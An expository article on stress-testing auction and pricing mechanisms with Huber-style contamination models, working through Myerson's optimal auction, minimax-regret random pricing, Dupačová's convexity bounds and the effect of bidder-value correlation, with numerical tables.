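# Contamination models: testing pricing and allocation mechanisms when the estimated distribution is wrong

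## What is a contamination model of an estimated distribution?

A contamination model is a mathematical description of an error in an estimated probability distribution. It supposes that the true distribution is a mixture of mostly the estimate, F, and some share of another distribution, B. Statisticians have used such models since the 1960s to study data that contain errors. In the theory of auctions and pricing, researchers use them to stress-test selling rules. They take the rule that would be best if F were exactly right and calculate what a seller would earn from it if the mixture were the true distribution.

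### The seller's problem

A seller has one item and one possible buyer. The buyer knows the most he would pay, but the seller has only an estimate of how likely each amount is. Economists call this private information the buyer's type, or in this setting his value, v, and write F(x) for the probability that v is at most x. If the seller posts a take-it-or-leave-it price r, she collects r whenever v is at least r, so her expected revenue is r(1−F(r)). If her estimate is the uniform distribution on [0,1], under which values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her expected revenue is r(1−r), which peaks at 1/4 when r = 1/2. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, works the same example on a scale from 0 to 100 and gets a price of 50 and a revenue of 25.

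A posted price is a simple mechanism, a rule that uses participants' reports to decide who gets the good and who pays what. With several bidders there are a huge number of possible mechanisms, but Myerson's revelation principle lets the seller consider only those in which bidders report their values and have no reason to lie. Such a mechanism can reproduce the equilibrium of any auction. The seller asks each bidder for his value, then plays the strategy that he would have used in the original auction. If a bidder could gain by lying to the seller, he could also have gained by changing his strategy in the original auction, which is impossible in equilibrium.

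Two conditions recur throughout the field. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy if no bidder can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Participation is voluntary if an honest bidder never ends up worse off than if he had stayed at home. (The technical names are incentive compatibility and individual rationality.)

The second-price auction with a reserve meets both. The highest bidder wins if his bid reaches the reserve, and he pays the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. His own bid affects whether he wins but not the price, so he cannot do better than to bid his value. Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, calculates the seller's expected revenue for two bidders with independent uniform values. Without a reserve, it is 1/3. A reserve of 1/2 raises it to 5/12, because the higher price when exactly one bidder meets the reserve more than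 makes up for the times the item goes unsold.

No truthful auction does better than 5/12 here, and Myerson's theory explains why. Its central quantity is now known as the virtual value:

φ(v) = v − (1−F(v))/f(v),

where f is the density of F. One way to read it is as marginal revenue. When a seller lowers her price slightly to v, she gains a sale at v to the buyers who were just short of the old price, and she loses a little on everyone who would have paid more. The density f(v) measures the first group and 1−F(v) the second. In a truthful auction where participation is voluntary and a bidder with the lowest value gains nothing, expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of whoever wins. The seller should therefore sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep the item if every virtual value is negative. For the uniform distribution φ(v) = 2v − 1, which crosses zero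 at 1/2, the price found above.

This recipe works directly only if the distribution is regular, which means that the virtual value never falls as the value rises. Otherwise a bidder could lose the item by raising his bid, and the mechanism would not be truthful. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are regular, but a distribution with two well-separated peaks generally is not. For such cases, Myerson has a more elaborate construction that flattens the virtual value where it dips. When all bidders' values come independently from the same regular distribution F, the best mechanism is the second-price auction with the right reserve, and F is used only to set that reserve.

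### What a wrong estimate puts at risk

Myerson noticed that the payment formula of his optimal auction does not contain the densities, so bidders still have every reason to take part and tell the truth even if the seller has the densities wrong. Her revenue suffers, however, and Myerson offered only the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning of operations research about that.

If a mechanism has no dominant strategy, an error in the estimated distribution can change how bidders behave as well as how much revenue the seller earns. Myerson constructs such a mechanism for two bidders whose values are each either 10 or 100 and tend to be the same. A bidder who reports 10 must accept a bet on his rival: he pays 30 if the rival's value is 100 and receives the equivalent of 15 if it is 10. A bidder whose value is 10 puts the chance of a high rival at 1/3, so he expects to break even on the bet.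 A bidder whose value is 100 puts that chance at 2/3, so if he reported 10 he would expect to lose 15 on the bet, which exactly cancels what he would gain from lying. The seller captures the whole value of the item. But if a low bidder in fact faced a high rival half the time, he would lose 7.5 on average and would do better to stay away. Wang, Koçyiğit and Rujeerapaiboon (2025), in *Equitable Auction Design with Provable Regret Guarantees*, rule out such bets by requiring truthfulness and voluntary participation at every possible combination of values. A change of distribution then does not change how bidders bid, so its effect on revenue can be calculated directly.

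How much a seller should worry depends on how she obtained F. Roughgarden describes a 2008 experiment at Yahoo in which the economists Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz used past bids to fit a value distribution to each of roughly half a million search keywords. The theoretically optimal reserve price was 30 or 40 cents for many keywords, while Yahoo was using 10 cents for all of them. Yahoo moved its reserves halfway towards the theoretical figures, and its auction revenue rose by several percent.

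Few sellers have bid data on half a million keywords. Government auctions are often infrequent, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they leave little data. Bayrak and Bichler (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, give the example of a firm that must judge a would-be franchisee when both the entrepreneur and the location may be unfamiliar. Such a firm may be able to extract little more than a lowest, a highest and an average value from its scarce data. Any full distribution it writes down is partly guesswork, so a mechanism tuned to the details of that distribution relies partly on guesses.

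### The mixture

To represent this kind of error, Wang and colleagues suppose that values in truth follow

(1−ε)F + εB.

Here F is the estimated distribution, B is an extremal distribution that makes the test hard, and ε, between 0 and 1, is the contamination level. The true distribution is F when ε = 0 and B when ε = 1.

The formula can be read as a draw in two stages, which *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) describes for contaminated data. The first stage selects the ordinary case with probability 1−ε or the contaminated case with probability ε. The second stage draws the value from F in the ordinary case and from B in the contaminated one. Nobody in the auction observes which case was selected. With ε = 0.1, the buyer's value comes from the distribution the seller estimated in about nine sales out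 of ten, and from a population she did not model in the tenth.

In the example of the seller with the uniform estimate, suppose B puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1. At ε = 0.1, the true distribution has probability 0.05 at 0 and 0.05 at 1, with the remaining 0.9 spread evenly in between. The average value is still 1/2, but the variance rises from about 0.083 to 0.1. The seller now makes a sale with probability 0.9(1−r) + 0.05 at any price r above 0 and up to 1.

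| Posted price | Expected revenue if the estimate is right | Expected revenue at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.236 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.53 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.246 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.184 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.050 |

The price of 1/2 still brings in exactly 1/4, because a buyer from B accepts it half the time, just as a uniform buyer does. The best price rises to about 0.528 because the buyers with value 1 will pay any price up to 1. A seller who knew the true distribution and charged that price would earn only 0.2507, which is the full-information benchmark. The seller who trusted her estimate and charged 1/2 gets 99.7% of that.

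A 10% contamination can therefore do little harm, even when B puts all its mass on the two extreme values. The harm depends on where that mass falls relative to the price. If B had put all its mass at 0.49, just under the posted price, no buyer drawn from B would have bought. The seller would have earned 0.225, about 18% less than the 0.274 earned at the best price.

In the mixture that Wang and colleagues use, F and B are joint distributions over all the bidders' values. The coin is tossed once per auction, so the values all come from F or all come from B. This can make bidders' values dependent even when they are independent under both F and B. For example, suppose there are two bidders, F is uniform between 0 and 1, and B puts all its weight on 0 and 1. If the first bidder's value is exactly 1, it must have come from B, because a uniform draw has zero probability of being exactly 1. The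 second bidder's value must then also be 0 or 1. B can also link the bidders' values directly, through a correlation parameter ρ.

The mixture also stops being regular as soon as ε exceeds zero, because Wang and colleagues' definition of regularity requires a density, and a distribution with mass on single points has none. Their closed-form solution for the best mechanism therefore no longer applies directly. To find the full-information benchmark, they replace the continuous range of values with a grid in steps of 0.01 and solve a linear program on it.

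### Designing without the estimate

A contamination test compares the nominal mechanism, which is optimal for F, with another mechanism, usually a robust one designed for the worst case instead of an estimate. The worst case is commonly defined in one of two ways.

One approach uses an ambiguity set, which is the set of distributions the designer considers possible. Bayrak and Bichler use either all distributions on a given range of values or only those whose mean also lies between stated bounds. The designer then picks the mechanism with the highest expected payoff under the least favourable distribution in the set. This can be very pessimistic if the set contains every distribution on the range, because the least favourable one then puts all its probability on the lowest possible value. If that value is above zero, the seller can do no better than to post it as her price. An ambiguity set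 can also consist of all mixtures of F with any distribution at a fixed ε. Choosing the best mechanism for that set is harder than testing a mechanism against one chosen B.

The other way is to use regret, which is the revenue the seller would have earned had she known the values, minus the revenue she did earn. A seller who posts a price of 1/2 has a regret of 1/2 when the buyer's value is 1, and almost 1/2 when the value is just below 1/2 and she sells nothing. She can lower her maximum regret by randomising. Suppose she sells to a buyer of value v with probability 1 + ln v when v is at least 1/e (about 0.37), and never otherwise. Above this threshold, the expected payment that keeps the rule truthful is v − 1/e, so her expected regret is 1/e. Below it, her regret is smaller. Wang and colleagues study auctions that must favour a particular group of bidders, and report that without this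 requirement the smallest worst-case regret any auction can achieve is 1/e of the highest possible value. The rule's attraction is that it does not depend on F, but for the same reason it can be expected to earn less than the nominal mechanism when F is right.

### Huber's contamination and the stress test

The mixture comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who used it in a 1964 paper on estimating a location parameter, the centre of a distribution. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls that paper the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures". Huber assumed that most observations follow a normal distribution and that a known fraction ε come from some other distribution, about which the statistician knows little. A single extreme observation can then move the ordinary sample mean any distance. Huber instead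 chose the centre that minimises a total penalty, where each observation's penalty grows with the square of its distance from the centre when that distance is small and only in proportion to the distance when it is large. The result lies between the mean and the median, and Huber showed that it has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, which was his measure of robustness.

An auction designer uses the same formula but gives its parts different roles. In Huber's problem, the data are contaminated and the statistician wants to recover the clean distribution. Bateni and Dalalyan give the example of an election poll in which some respondents hide their real intentions, and the pollster wants the true vote shares despite the false answers. In the stress test, the clean part, F, is the seller's estimate, and the mixture is the true distribution. Buyers drawn from B are real buyers,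 so their payments count.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish Huber contamination from a later shift in the distribution by when each occurs. Huber contamination occurs before the decision, while the data are being collected, and the statistician can hope to undo it. A shift after the decision cannot be undone, so the decision-maker has to guard against it in advance. Blanchet and colleagues therefore call the statistician's attitude optimistic and the decision-maker's pessimistic.

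Suppose the seller's records of past buyers show 5% with a value of 0, 5% with a value of 1 and the rest spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she thinks the entries at 0 and 1 are recording errors, she has Huber's problem, since sellers can have corrupted records too. She should discount those entries, recover the uniform distribution and charge 1/2. In the stress test, her records look uniform, so she charges 1/2, and the buyers with values of 0 and 1 arrive afterwards.

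## How does a mechanism's payoff change as contamination grows?

If a seller keeps the same mechanism while ε rises from 0 to 1, her expected payoff moves along a straight line. Suppose the mechanism earns M_F on average when the values come from F, and M_B when they come from B. Under the mixture, F applies with probability 1−ε and B with probability ε, so the mechanism earns

(1−ε)M_F + εM_B.

The payoffs under F and B, M_F and M_B, therefore determine the payoff at every contamination level. If F is uniform on [0, 1] and B puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1, a price of 1/2 earns 1/4 under both, so revenue is the same at every ε. A price of 0.8 earns 0.16 under F and 0.40 under B, so revenue rises by 0.024 for every ten percentage points of contamination. With several bidders, B also specifies the correlation ρ between their values, so changing ρ changes M_B but not M_F.

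The payoff plotted against the contamination level is a straight line only if the payoff is an average. Dupačová and Polívka (2007), in *Stress testing for VaR and CVaR*, also study value at risk (VaR), a quantile of an investor's losses exceeded only with a small chosen probability. When the list of possible losses is finite and contamination adds one more bad scenario, VaR can stay constant up to a certain contamination level, then jump to the next loss on the list, and continue in steps. A seller who judged an auction by its revenue in a bad year would see steps too.

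The line would also bend if bidders changed their bids as ε changed, but truthful reporting as a dominant strategy rules that out.

The slope of the line is M_B − M_F. If values are unbounded, the line can be arbitrarily steep. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a single value placed far enough away moves an expectation by any amount, however small ε is. But if values lie between 0 and 1, a posted price earns between 0 and 1, so 10% contamination can change its revenue by at most 0.1.

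### A price that ignores the estimate

The natural alternative to the price of 1/2 is the rule that minimizes maximum regret. *Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) derives this rule for a seller who knows only the range of possible values. She draws her price at random from an interval whose lower end is well above zero. This prices out buyers with low values, who cannot cause her much regret.

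When values lie between 0 and 1, the random price p has density 1/p on the interval from 1/e to 1. The chance that p is at most v is 1 + ln v, so posting this price implements the randomised selling rule of the previous section. As before, a buyer with value v above 1/e pays v − 1/e on average, and the seller's regret never exceeds 1/e.

A second argument, which Hartline (2026) sets out in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* as a game against an adversary, shows that no rule has a maximum regret below 1/e. The adversary draws the buyer's value so that it is at least p with probability 1/(ep), for every p between 1/e and 1, which leaves a probability of 1/e on the value 1 itself. Every price in that interval then earns p × 1/(ep) = 1/e, and lower prices earn less, so the seller cannot get more than 1/e however she randomises. The average value under this distribution is 2/e. Her average regret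 is therefore at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e, so at least one value must give her a regret that large. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) extends the result to values between a and b, where the minimax regret is b/e if a is at most b/e, and a ln(b/a) if a is larger.

Hartline compares the minimax-regret rule with two alternatives for values between 1 and some maximum h. A seller who wants the highest guaranteed revenue posts a price of 1. A seller who wants the highest guaranteed fraction of the best attainable revenue randomises the price over the whole range, which guarantees a fraction of 1/(1 + ln h). With h = 10, that fraction is about 30% and the maximum regret is 6.97. The minimax-regret rule lowers the maximum regret to 3.68 but guarantees no revenue. Hartline prefers the fraction criterion when a mechanism has to work at any scale. When values range from 0 to 1, however,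 both alternatives guarantee nothing because the lowest value is zero, and only the regret criterion still gives a useful rule.

When values follow the uniform estimate, a buyer with value v above 1/e pays v − 1/e on average under the random price, and buyers below 1/e pay nothing. The seller therefore earns (1−1/e)²/2, or about 0.200 per buyer, a fifth less than the nominal 0.25. The price exceeds 1/2 in 69% of draws and averages 0.63, which is too high for uniform buyers. The random price does well when values follow B, because half the buyers have value 1 and pay 1−1/e on average, so the seller earns about 0.316 per buyer.

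### The break-even contamination level

The difference between two straight lines is itself a straight line, and it can cross zero only once unless it is zero throughout. Two fixed mechanisms therefore change places at most once as ε grows. Write N_F and N_B for what the nominal mechanism earns under F and under B, and R_F and R_B for the robust one. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the break-even contamination level:

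ε* = (N_F − R_F) / [(N_F − R_F) + (R_B − N_B)].

N_F − R_F is the seller's loss from using the robust mechanism when the estimate is right, and R_B − N_B is the gain from using it when B applies. If the gain is negative, the robust mechanism is worse at every level of contamination because it earns less under both F and B. Otherwise, the seller should switch to the robust mechanism once the odds of contamination, ε/(1−ε), exceed the ratio of the loss to the gain.

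Switching prices loses the seller 0.250 − 0.200 = 0.050 under her estimate and gains her 0.316 − 0.250 = 0.066 under B, which puts the break-even level near 0.43. She would therefore have to expect more than about 43% of buyers to come from B before switching raised her expected payoff.

The nominal price yields 1/2 from each buyer with a value of at least 1/2 and nothing from the rest, while the random price yields v − 1/e on average from a buyer with value v above 1/e. The random price therefore does better only on buyers with values between 0.37 and 0.50 or above 0.87. If B put all its mass at 0.7, the random price would be worse at every ε.

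### The full-information benchmark is convex

A seller who knew the true distribution would change her mechanism as ε changed. Her payoff is the full-information benchmark, φ(ε). (From here on, φ denotes this benchmark, as in the literature on contamination bounds, and not the virtual value.) Each available mechanism's payoff is a straight line in ε. At each ε the informed seller picks the mechanism whose line is highest, so φ is the upper envelope of these lines.

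Such an edge is always convex, which means that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. At the level halfway between two contamination levels, the best mechanism earns the average of its payoffs at the two outer levels. At each outer level, φ is at least as high as that mechanism's payoff, because the informed seller could have used that mechanism there too. So φ at the halfway level is at most the average of φ at the outer levels, and the same reasoning works for any other level between the two.

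With one buyer the benchmark has a formula. Every truthful mechanism for a single buyer amounts to a lottery over posted prices, and a lottery cannot earn more than the best price in it, so the informed seller just needs the best price. At a price r she earns

r[(1−ε)(1−r) + ε/2],

which is highest at r = (1−ε/2)/(2(1−ε)). Substituting this price gives

φ(ε) = (1−ε/2)² / (4(1−ε)).

The seller's best price rises from 1/2 as ε grows and reaches 1 at ε = 2/3. Beyond that point, she sells only to buyers with value 1 and earns ε/2.

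The nominal price earns 0.25, which is ε²/(16(1−ε)) less than the benchmark. This loss from not knowing about the contamination grows roughly with the square of ε. It is 0.0007 at ε = 0.1 and 0.0031 at ε = 0.2, still just over 1% of the benchmark. This is why the 10% contamination in the previous section did so little harm.

### Dupačová's bounds

In most auctions the benchmark has no such formula, and researchers have to solve a new optimisation problem for every ε. Jitka Dupačová, a mathematician at Charles University in Prague, developed a way to avoid most of that work in stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with decisions made before a random outcome is known. *Stress Testing via Contamination* (Dupačová, 2006) traces the idea of mixing in a second distribution to the statistician von Mises. Dupačová fixes the second distribution in advance, as an auction designer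 fixes B, which reduces every question about a wrong distribution to a question about one number, ε.

Her problems are mostly about minimising a cost, which makes the optimal value concave in ε. For a seller who maximises revenue it is convex and the inequalities turn round:

φ(0) + εφ′(0+) ≤ φ(ε) ≤ (1−ε)φ(0) + εφ(1).

Here φ′(0+) is the slope of the benchmark as contamination begins. Both bounds follow from convexity alone, since a convex curve lies above its tangents and below its chords. If only one mechanism is optimal for F, then under mild continuity conditions φ′(0+) equals N_B − φ(0), and the lower bound becomes (1−ε)φ(0) + εN_B, which is the nominal mechanism's own payoff. If several mechanisms are optimal for F, each one's payoff line is a valid lower bound, and φ′(0+) is the slope of the line for the mechanism that does best under B.

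The two bounds differ by ε(φ(1) − N_B), so a seller who keeps her nominal mechanism loses at most this much by not knowing the true distribution. She needs only three payoffs to calculate both bounds: the best payoff under F, the best payoff under B, and the nominal mechanism's payoff under B.

In the example, φ(0) is 0.25, φ(1) is 0.5 and N_B is 0.25. At ε = 0.2, the lower bound is 0.25 and the upper bound is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. The true benchmark is 0.253, close to the lower bound. The upper bound is what the seller would earn if she knew before each sale whether the buyer came from F or B, and charged 1/2 or 1 accordingly. The benchmark is much lower because she knows only the proportions of the two kinds of buyer.

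With a different B, the benchmark can be close to the upper bound instead. Suppose again that B puts all its mass at 0.49, just under the nominal price. At ε = 0.1 the lower bound is 0.225, the upper bound is 0.274, and the benchmark is 0.2739. A price of 0.49 is almost optimal for uniform buyers and exactly optimal for buyers from B, so the informed seller loses almost nothing by charging both groups the same price. The tangent at ε = 0 does not help here, because the best price drops from 0.50 to 0.49 as soon as about one buyer in 5,000 comes from B.

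Treating F as the contamination of B, instead of B as the contamination of F, gives a second lower bound. The best price under B alone is 1, which earns ε/2 in the mixture, so φ(ε) is at least the larger of 0.25 and ε/2. When ε is at least 2/3, φ(ε) equals ε/2.

Dupačová's *Scenario Based Stochastic Programs* also connects the starting slope to the influence curve, a tool from robust statistics that measures how much an estimate moves when a little contamination is added at a single point. For the uniform seller, the curve has only two levels. Adding a few buyers at a single value raises the best attainable revenue at a rate of 1/4 per unit of ε if that value is 1/2 or more, and lowers it at the same rate if the value is below 1/2. The slope for any B is the average of these rates over the buyers in B. If half of B is at 0 and half is at 1, the rates average to zero, which is why the revenue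 line for the nominal price is flat.

A simpler stress test compares only the two end values, φ(0) and φ(1). Dupačová warns that this can mislead. Suppose every buyer in B has a value of 0.25. The best revenue is then 0.25 under both F and B, but only 0.20 at ε = 0.2, so a seller who checked only the end values might wrongly conclude that contamination does not matter. At ε = 0.2, a price of 1/2 loses the buyers from B and a price of 0.25 undercharges the buyers from F, and each price earns 0.20.

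### A stress test of a portfolio

Dupačová and Polívka tested the bounds on the problem of an investor who splits her money among twelve indexes, four of stocks and eight of government bonds, with at most 30% in any one. She wants the lowest conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average loss in the worst 1% of months. They fitted a stressed distribution to the months when US stock returns were in their lowest 25%, and an ordinary distribution to the remaining months. Each distribution had 5,184 equally likely scenarios.

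The best portfolio for ordinary months had a CVaR of 1.731%, and the best portfolio for bad months had a CVaR of 1.765%. The two are close because the investor switches portfolios for the bad months, selling the 13% she held in US stocks and owning only bonds. If she had kept the ordinary portfolio, her CVaR in the bad months would have been 2.607%.

For an equal mixture of the two distributions, the lowest possible CVaR is between 1.75% and 1.95%. An investor who finds those bounds precise enough does not need to solve the pooled problem, which has 10,368 scenarios. But the interval is widest near 10% contamination, where the published figures imply bounds of about 1.73% and 2.10%. An investor with a reasonable model would most want tight bounds at low contamination levels like this.

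Part of the slack arises because the calculation writes CVaR as an average, which is needed to get the straight line. To do this, it treats the threshold above which a loss counts as one of the worst as a second decision, alongside the portfolio. The bound that starts from ordinary months keeps both fixed, and a threshold set for ordinary months is much too low for bad ones. As a result, the fixed pair gives 6.309% under stress, while the portfolio alone would give 2.607%.

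Bounds can also be very tight if the contaminating distribution is close to the estimated one. In *Stress Testing for Risk-Averse Stochastic Programs*, Dupačová and Kozmík fitted a distribution to the prices of twelve assets on the Prague Stock Exchange, then raised the variance by 20% to get the contaminating distribution. At 50% contamination, the gap between the bounds was 0.06% in a problem with three decision stages. With five stages they could no longer solve the problem exactly, and the gap was 0.41% or 1.06%, depending on how cautiously they estimated the upper bound. These results don't show that portfolios are safe from bad estimates in general, since a 20% rise in variance is a mild test.

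### When the permitted mechanisms depend on the distribution

The proof of convexity relies on what the best mechanism at one contamination level would earn at two others. The proof fails if the seller is not allowed to use that mechanism at those two levels, so Dupačová requires the set of permitted decisions to be the same for every distribution.

The upper bound can fail when the seller must meet a constraint on average. Suppose a regulator requires the uniform seller to sell at least 60% of the time on average. Under F she can then charge at most 0.40, which earns 0.24. Let every buyer in B have a value of 0.45, so that under B she charges 0.45 and always sells, earning 0.45. At ε = 0.2 the upper bound would be 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.282. But a price of 0.45 now sells 64% of the time, which meets the requirement, and earns 0.288. The benchmark exceeds the bound because contamination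 allows a price that was forbidden under F.

In auctions, whether a mechanism satisfies a constraint can depend on the distribution F. Myerson's mechanism with the side bets satisfies voluntary participation only for one set of beliefs about the rival, and an equity rule, which guarantees a favoured group of bidders some share of the item, also depends on F if it has to hold only on average. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem because their constraints, including the equity rule, hold at every combination of values, so the same mechanisms are available whatever the distribution.

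When a constraint must depend on the distribution, weaker bounds still hold. Kopa and Dupačová (2018), in *Contamination and stress testing in stochastic programming*, took 53 weeks of returns on nine European stock indexes, ending on 3 October 2008, and added the following week, when the indexes fell by between 18% and 29%. Their investor minimises her expected loss while keeping CVaR under a cap, and the portfolio she chose before the crash breaks the cap in the crash week. Their upper bound matched the true optimum up to a contamination of 4.3%, a little over twice the weight of an ordinary week, but is not guaranteed to hold beyond that. Kopa and Rusý (2023), in *Robustness of stochastic programs with endogenous randomness via contamination*, extend the analysis to problems in which the decision itself changes the probabilities. A reserve price that deters some bidders would be an example.

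### Payoffs as a share of the benchmark

Dividing a mechanism's payoff by φ(ε) gives the share of attainable revenue that the seller captures. This makes results comparable across distributions but turns the straight lines into curves.

| ε | Price 1/2 | Random price | Benchmark | Share, price 1/2 | Share, random price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.223 | 0.253 | 98.8% | 88.1% |
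| 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.267 | 93.8% | 92.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.306 | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 0.400 | 62.5% | 73.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.316 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 63.2% |

The break-even level stays at 0.43 because at each ε both payoffs are divided by the same benchmark. The nominal price's share of that benchmark falls from 100% to 50%, although its revenue is constant. The random price's revenue rises with ε, but its share peaks at about 92% just before the break-even level and then falls by almost a third. Both shares fall because of the benchmark, which rises steeply once the informed seller can concentrate on the buyers with value 1.

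Expected regret in Bergemann and Schlag's sense is the buyers' mean value minus expected revenue, so it stays linear in ε. The mean value is 1/2 under both F and B. The nominal price therefore has an expected regret of 0.25 throughout, while that of the random price falls steadily from 0.300 to 0.184 as ε rises. Between ε = 0.43 and ε = 1, the random price does increasingly well by this measure and increasingly badly by the other, even though the buyers and the prices they pay are the same.

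## What do the extremal distribution and the correlation parameter do?

With one buyer, the extremal distribution only has to specify how often each value occurs. With two bidders, it must also specify how often their high values coincide. Wang and colleagues control this with a single number, ρ, between −1 and +1. Under their distribution, B^ρ, each bidder's value is either 0 or the highest value he could have. If that highest value is 1 for both bidders, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

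| | Second bidder's value is 0 | Second bidder's value is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First bidder's value is 0** | (1+ρ)/4 | (1−ρ)/4 |
| **First bidder's value is 1** | (1−ρ)/4 | (1+ρ)/4 |

Each row and each column adds up to 1/2, whatever ρ is. Each bidder therefore has a value of 1 with probability 1/2, and ρ does not affect his marginal distribution, which is the distribution of his value when nothing is known about his rival's. ρ changes only the correlation between the two values. At ρ = +1 they are always equal, at ρ = 0 they are independent, and at ρ = −1 exactly one bidder has a value of 1.

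The parameter ρ is also the usual correlation coefficient. The product of the two values is 1 with probability (1+ρ)/4 and 0 otherwise, so the covariance is (1+ρ)/4 − 1/4 = ρ/4. Each value has variance 1/4, so the correlation is ρ. Wang and colleagues sometimes lower one bidder's maximum to 0.8, which doesn't change the correlation.

The correlation can take any value from −1 to +1 only because each bidder's value is high exactly half the time. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) shows that if each value were high three quarters of the time, the correlation could not fall below −1/3. Both values would then be high together at least half the time, so they could not always be opposites. Splitting the probability equally between 0 and 1 also gives each value a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a distribution on [0, 1].

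### Correlation in the mixture

The true distribution in the test is the mixture of F and B^ρ, so its correlation is not ρ unless ε = 1. Wang and colleagues use an estimate in which two bidders have independent values, each following the Beta(2,2) distribution. This distribution has density 6x(1−x), a symmetric hump between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/20, a fifth of the variance under B^ρ.

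The covariance of a mixture is normally the weighted average of the two covariances plus a term for the difference between the two sets of means. Here every mean is 1/2, so that extra term is zero and the covariance is ερ/4. The variance of each value is (1−ε)/20 + ε/4, or (1+4ε)/20. The correlation in the mixture is therefore

5ερ/(1+4ε).

The correlation is 0.36ρ at ε = 0.1 and 0.83ρ at ε = 0.5. A small share of contamination has a large effect on it because values from B^ρ lie much further from the mean than the other values do.

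Setting ρ = 0 makes the two values uncorrelated at every ε, but they are independent only if ε is 0 or 1. At ε = 0.1, each bidder has a value of exactly 1 with probability 0.05. If the values were independent, both bidders would have a value of 1 in 0.25% of auctions, but they do in 2.5% because either both values come from B or neither does. The test with ρ = 0 therefore departs from the estimate both by moving each bidder's values to the extremes and by making the size of one bidder's deviation from the mean informative about the size of the other's.

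### Two uniform bidders and a reserve

The effect of ρ on revenue is easiest to see with uniform estimates, where the algebra is short. Suppose two bidders have independent uniform values under F, and the seller runs a second-price auction with reserve r. Without a reserve she earns 1/3. With one, she gains when exactly one bidder reaches the reserve, which happens with probability 2r(1−r). The winner then pays r instead of his rival's value, which averages r/2. She loses the sale when both are below r, which happens with probability r² and costs her r/3 on average. Her revenue under F is therefore

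1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³.

Under B^ρ, she collects 1 if both values are high and r if only one is, so she earns

(1+ρ)/4 + r(1−ρ)/2.

The effect of ρ on revenue depends on the reserve. With no reserve, revenue is (1+ρ)/4, which rises from 0 to 1/2 as ρ goes from −1 to +1, because the seller earns money only when both bidders are high. With a reserve of 1, revenue is (3−ρ)/4, which falls from 1 to 1/2 over the same range, because the seller needs only one high bidder. With the nominal reserve of 1/2, revenue is 1/2 for every ρ.

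Under B^ρ, the higher value averages (3−ρ)/4, and no auction can earn more than that. The nominal auction's revenue does not change with ρ, so it captures all of the attainable revenue when ρ = +1, two thirds when ρ = 0 and half when ρ = −1. Its relative loss is therefore largest under negative correlation. Wang and colleagues' simulations, which add an equity requirement, also show a faster decline for negative ρ.

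If the seller knew the mixture but could change only the reserve, she would choose the one that maximises the weighted average of the two revenue formulas. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = (1+√(1+2κ))/4, where κ = ε(1−ρ)/(1−ε).

This reserve reaches 1 when κ = 4 and stays there for any larger κ. At ρ = −1 that happens once two thirds of auctions are contaminated, and at ρ = 0 once four fifths are. At ρ = +1, κ is zero and the best reserve remains 1/2. For ε = 0.2, the figures are:

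| ρ | Best reserve | Revenue with reserve 1/2 | Revenue with best reserve | Full-information benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.604 | 0.433 | 0.444 | 0.533 |
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.433 | 0.436 | 0.483 |
| +1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Correcting the reserve brings in at most 2.5% more, but the full-information benchmark is up to 23% above the nominal auction's revenue. The difference arises because a fully informed seller can use one bidder's report to set the other's price. If a bidder reports 0 or 1, she knows that both values came from B^ρ and charges the other bidder 1. After any other report, she knows that the values came from F and charges the other bidder the larger of that report and 1/2. If both bidders are willing to pay 1, she picks one at random. Neither bidder can influence his own price, so both still report truthfully.

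This mechanism earns the maximum possible revenue under both F and B^ρ, so the benchmark equals Dupačová's upper bound. In the one-buyer example, the benchmark was far below that bound because the seller had no second report to learn from. The bids provide the same clue in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the discretised estimate puts no probability on a value of 0 and about 0.03% on a value of 1. A low score against this benchmark is therefore partly a penalty for not recognising contaminated auctions from the bids, which would be much harder if the contaminating values were spread out.

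The choice of ρ also affects the comparison with a robust mechanism. If the seller draws her reserve from the random-price distribution of the previous section, her regret still never exceeds 1/e. Revenue under B^ρ is linear in the reserve, so it depends only on the average reserve, which is 1−1/e, or about 0.632. The random reserve therefore earns 0.066(1−ρ) more than the nominal one under B^ρ, and 0.073 less under F. The break-even contamination level is about 36% for ρ = −1, 53% for ρ = 0 and 69% for ρ = 0.5. At ρ = +1 the random reserve never earns more. A researcher who reports a single break-even level is therefore assuming a value of ρ, and that assumption matters as much as the choice of mechanism.

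### Extremal, worst-case and best-case distributions

B^ρ is extremal because it puts all its probability on the corners of the set of possible values, but it is not the worst case for the seller. The nominal auction earns 5/12 if her estimate is right and 1/2 under B^ρ, so this contamination raises her revenue. She would earn nothing if both bidders always had a value of 0.49, just below her reserve. Researchers can also choose contaminants that put no probability on the corners, such as the truncated normal distributions used to test inspection mechanisms.

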